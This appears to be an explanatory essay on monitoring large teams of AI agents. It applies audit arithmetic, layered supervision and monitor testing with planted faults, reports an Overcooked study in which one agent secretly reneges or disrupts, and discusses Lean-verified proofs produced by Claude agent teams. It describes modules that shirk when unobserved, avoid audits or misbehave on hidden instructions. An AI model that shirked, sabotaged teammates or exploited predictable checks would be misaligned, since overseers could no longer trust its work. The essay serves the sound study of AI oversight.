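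| Chance of checking a shortlisted decision | Chance of checking any other | Variance if the judge is right | Variance if the judge is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 9% | 0.9% | 2.5 | 27.5 | 15 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.25 | 50 | 25 |

Spending half the budget on the shortlist gains nothing, because the estimates become so noisy when the judge is wrong. A moderate preference for the shortlist reduces the variance by 40%. Judges still often misidentify the step that caused a failure, so developers should probably keep spending most of the budget on random checks.

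### Random audits

The developer need not check every action of a module that responds to penalties. If the module gains g by shirking, and an audit with probability q leads to a penalty of F, shirking doesn't pay when

q × F > g

With a gain of 0.1 and a penalty of 2, auditing slightly more than 5% of actions is enough.

The share of actions that the developer must audit barely rises as the team grows. In the earlier example of people who share output equally, a member of a ten-person team gains 0.405 by dropping from full effort to the selfish level. In a team of a thousand the gain is 0.499, and it can never exceed 0.5, the cost of full effort. With a penalty of 5, the developer must audit about 8% of actions in the small team and 10% in the large one, so the total number of audits grows only slightly faster than the team.

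Mistaken audits cost more. Suppose an auditor detects shirking with probability d and wrongly blames honest work with probability f. The condition becomes

q × (d − f) × F > g

because a penalty that falls on honest work gives the module no reason to work honestly. If d is 0.7 and f is 0.5, the necessary rate in the first example rises from 5% to 25%. An honest module then loses an average of 0.25 per action to false accusations, more than twice what it could gain by shirking. If it can avoid audits by doing nothing, it may well learn to do so.

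The condition suggests that audits can be very rare if the penalty is enormous. A 10% chance of losing 2 and a 0.1% chance of losing 200 both give a shirker an expected loss of 0.2, but the second requires only a hundredth of the audits. The two may deter a person who has read the rules about equally well, but a module that learns only from its own rewards has to experience the penalties before they can deter it.

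The module's loss from each act of shirking has a variance of 0.36 with the frequent penalty and about 40 with the rare one. To detect at two standard errors that shirking leaves it 0.1 worse off on average, the module must shirk about 144 times with the frequent penalty and 16,000 times with the rare one. About 15 of those acts lead to an audit in either case. The rare penalty therefore doesn't reduce the number of audits of shirking during training, and the module shirks about a hundred times as often before it learns not to. A language model might respond to a rule in its instructions without this experience, but the developer would have to test that.

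### Layers of monitors

Monitors need watching too. Suppose each monitor can supervise ten subordinates, who may be workers or other monitors. A thousand workers need 100 monitors, who need 10 above them, who need 1 at the top. The number of monitors stays at about 11% of the number of workers however large the organization becomes, so the salaries or computation they require do not limit its size.

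The number of layers does grow. If each layer passes on 95% of what matters, the share that reaches the top falls as follows.

| Workers | Monitors | Monitors as a share of workers | Layers | Share that reaches the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 111 | 11.1% | 3 | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 111,111 | 11.1% | 6 | 74% |

Losing another 12 percentage points is fairly minor when the workforce grows a thousandfold, but it could still matter to a team with thin margins. Suppose each worker or monitor costs 1, each worker's output is worth 1.3, and output has value only in proportion to the share that reaches the top. With a thousand workers, the value per worker is 1.115 and the cost is 1.111, so the team barely breaks even. With a million, the value falls to 0.96 and the team loses money. It would help if each monitor could supervise more subordinates. With a hundred per monitor, a million workers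 would need only three layers, and monitors would number about 1% of workers.

In these figures, the 5% is an accident of communication. *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) considers supervisors who shirk on purpose. It finds that the loss of control through successive layers may limit the firm's size if employees can tell when someone is checking on them, but need not if they can't tell.

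Suppose each supervisor watches ten subordinates, one at a time, and people work only when they see someone watching. The workers under a diligent supervisor then work a tenth of the time. If the supervisor also works only when the boss is watching, the workers work a hundredth of the time, and each new layer divides their effort by ten again. If instead nobody can see a check coming, everyone faces a 10% chance of detection at every moment, and a penalty of more than ten times the gain from shirking keeps people at work in every layer. Only the person at the top needs another motive, and Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the monitor keep the profit.

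Surprise checks are easy with AI modules, because the developer can record all the work and choose what to audit afterward. The developer can also test a monitor by planting faults in the work and counting how many it reports. This doesn't require a more capable monitor, because the developer already knows where the faults are. If there are 20 planted faults, a monitor that normally catches 90% will miss about two, while one that approves everything without reading it will miss them all.

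An employer would have to repeat this test for each human monitor. A million workers would need 111,111 monitors, and testing them would take more than two million planted faults. If the monitors are instead copies of one model with the same instructions, a single large test covers them all, provided that the planted faults resemble the real ones in each monitor's part of the work.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

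Copied monitors may all miss the same faults. If three monitors each miss 10% of faults independently, all three miss only one fault in a thousand. Suppose instead that no copy can recognize 5% of faults, and that each copy independently misses about 5.3% of the others. A single copy still misses 10% overall, but any number of copies together will miss at least 5%, and the third copy adds almost nothing. Similarly, thirty of Bertalanič and Fortuna's debating agents were worth fewer than two independent ones.

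The monitor misses a larger share of faults when the worker is also a copy of the same model and checks its own work before submitting it. Suppose the work contains 100 faults, 5 of which the model cannot recognize. The worker finds and corrects about 90 of the other 95, leaving about 5 ordinary faults and the 5 unrecognizable ones. The monitor catches nearly all the ordinary faults and none of the others, so it misses about half of the faults that reach it. A test on faults that no worker had checked would have put its miss rate at 10%. A developer who plants faults to test a monitor should therefore use ones that have already survived a worker's own check.

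Shared mistakes do less harm in a chain of command. The fall from 86% to 74% assumed that each layer loses a different 5% of what matters. If all the layers are copies that overlook the same 5%, only the first layer loses anything, and 95% reaches the top through six layers. Copied monitors are poor at catching one another's oversights when several check the same work, but they may pass information up a hierarchy with less cumulative loss than a varied staff would.

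These figures are invented, and the right mixture of monitors depends on how much the errors of real models overlap on the task. Using different models, or a test that doesn't use a model, would reduce the overlap. A developer can measure the overlap by giving two monitors the same planted faults. If each misses 10% of the faults and both miss the same 1% or so, their errors are roughly independent. If both miss the same 8%, the second monitor adds little.

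### Teammates as monitors

Agents can also watch one another, which avoids a separate monitoring layer. If each agent watches every other, a team of four has 12 pairs of watcher and watched, and a team of a thousand has 999,000. Assigning each agent three teammates to watch would reduce the larger team's total to 3,000, but watching would still take attention away from the agent's own work.

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, measured this cost in a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini each had a role in making soup, such as delivering ingredients or managing the pots, and could chat while they worked. In three-quarters of the 720 games, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. There were three kinds of misbehavior:

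- The "reneger" promised to do one thing and did another.
- The "misallocator" did useful work that belonged to someone else.
- The "disruptor" left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables, which slowed down everyone after it.

The other agents could see a record of what every player had done. They directed a correction at the culprit in 90% of games with a reneger, 88% with a misallocator and 97% with a disruptor. But they took about 30 actions longer to notice the disruptor than either of the others, and the disruptor did the most damage. Its individual moves looked harmless, and the harm appeared only in the team's progress over time.

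Heo and colleagues found that recovery was associated with messages that both named the faulty agent and described what had gone wrong. Naming the agent alone did not reliably help. Messages that did both appeared in 61% of games with a reneger, where teams recovered measurably, but in only 31% of games with a disruptor, where any recovery was too small to distinguish from chance. The messages may not have caused the recovery, since the reneger's faults may simply have been easier both to describe and to repair.

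Heo and colleagues fixed the culprit's behavior in advance, so their experiment tests whether the rest of a team can work around a bad member, not whether monitoring discourages shirking. When the culprit was the reneger, in nearly half of the corrections another agent changed its own plan to cover the work and didn't try to make the reneger do it. Human teammates might eventually resent this, but it seems a sensible response for a team of programs.

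Heo and colleagues also gave some teams stronger instructions to identify whoever was causing a problem and confront that agent directly. This helped against the disruptor, but it reduced the output of teams with no bad member by 37.5%. Suppose a team with no bad member normally makes 8 soups and a team with one makes 4. The stronger instructions would reduce the first team's output to 5. Even if they raised the second team's output to 5 as well, a gain of 1 soup against a loss of 3, total output across many such teams would rise only if more than three-quarters of them had a bad member.

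The loss would probably be smaller in work that can wait for a review. In the kitchen, every message took time from a task that ended after 180 seconds. Heo and colleagues conclude that teams should target their vigilance instead of raising it everywhere, which fits the arithmetic of random audits. If a separate monitor made a few surprise checks, the cooks could at least keep cooking.

### Output that is cheap to check

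Much of the effort of monitoring many modules goes into tracing a result back to the ones that produced it. A developer who can easily check the result itself may not need to know which modules did what.

Mathematical proof is the best example. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that dozens of Claude agents had used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The project took 11 days, about 6 billion output tokens and occasional directions from a researcher. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which others.

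*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic repeated the feat in November with 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping. The agents received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas (minor results) from the earlier proof. Nobody told them how to divide the work. They claimed tasks and shared notes through a database, and submitted proofs to a common code repository, where a grader checked them. The harness, the software that ran the agents, also sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going.

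The team finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the September project and producing a proof a seventh as long. At the public price for Fable 5.2, 2 billion output tokens cost about $80,000, or $80 per agent. That estimate excludes input tokens, computers and monitoring, and Anthropic's costs are presumably lower than its prices. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* priced the September output at $300,000 on the same basis. The November agents also used a newer model and had some of the earlier lemmas, so the difference doesn't show how much the larger team saved.

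Lean cannot measure how hard an agent worked, but it can still verify the theorem because it rejects a false step no matter which agent wrote it. The list of 60 statements also divided one joint output into 60 smaller ones that the grader could check separately. An idle agent would have wasted some of the budget, but it could not have gotten a bad proof accepted on the reputation of the other 999.

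Anthropic did monitor the agents for safety. A classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed every action afterward. Martin doesn't give the cost of this monitoring, so the figures here are a rough estimate. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, lists uncached input (text the model has not recently processed) at $8 per million tokens. A copy of the same model reading all 2 billion output tokens once would cost $16,000, a fifth of the price of writing them. If it also reread ten tokens of context for every new one at the full price, the total would be $176,000, more than twice the price of the work. Either way, the cost of reading everything stays roughly proportional to the cost of the work, however many agents there are.

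People can check such a proof by reading very little of it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, examined the September proof. The Next Web reports that he compiled the code, ran the standard checking tool and had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He then inspected these lines, about 100 out of 13.4 million, for signs of cheating.

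Lean shows that a proof is valid, but not that it proves what its readers think it proves. For the September proof, a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched an existing statement of it. This check is harder when nobody has written the statements in Lean before. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 agents over a week to formalize a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages. This cost about $100,000, or $300 for each of the book's 340 main theorems and definitions. One reviewing agent compared each proposed statement with the book, and another reviewed the quality of the code. A change was accepted only if both approved it and the whole project still compiled. Other agents tracked progress on the main theorems to keep the group from drifting into side issues.

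The checking caused delays even though each check used few resources. Changes had to pass one at a time through a single queue, which more agents would have made longer. By the time a change reached the front, it might no longer fit with the rest of the project. Gloeckle and colleagues describe this queue as a choke point. They count about 3,300 successful agents, and if each merged one change, the queue had to handle one every three minutes for a week.

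They suggest testing changes in batches. If 1% of changes are faulty, a batch of 16 has an 85% chance of passing its first test. If it fails because of one bad change, the developer can find that change in four more tests by testing half of the remaining candidates each time. One further test then covers the other 15 changes together. On average, 16 changes need fewer than two tests. This works for any check that can cover several pieces of work at once, provided faults are rare.

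Judging whether the code is good enough for other people to build on takes much longer. Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs, does not accept reviews by AI. The Next Web reports that Mathlib already had about 3,000 proposed changes open in September. A person who could review 1,000 lines a day would need about 36 years to review the September proof and about five years to review the November proof, which is a seventh as long.
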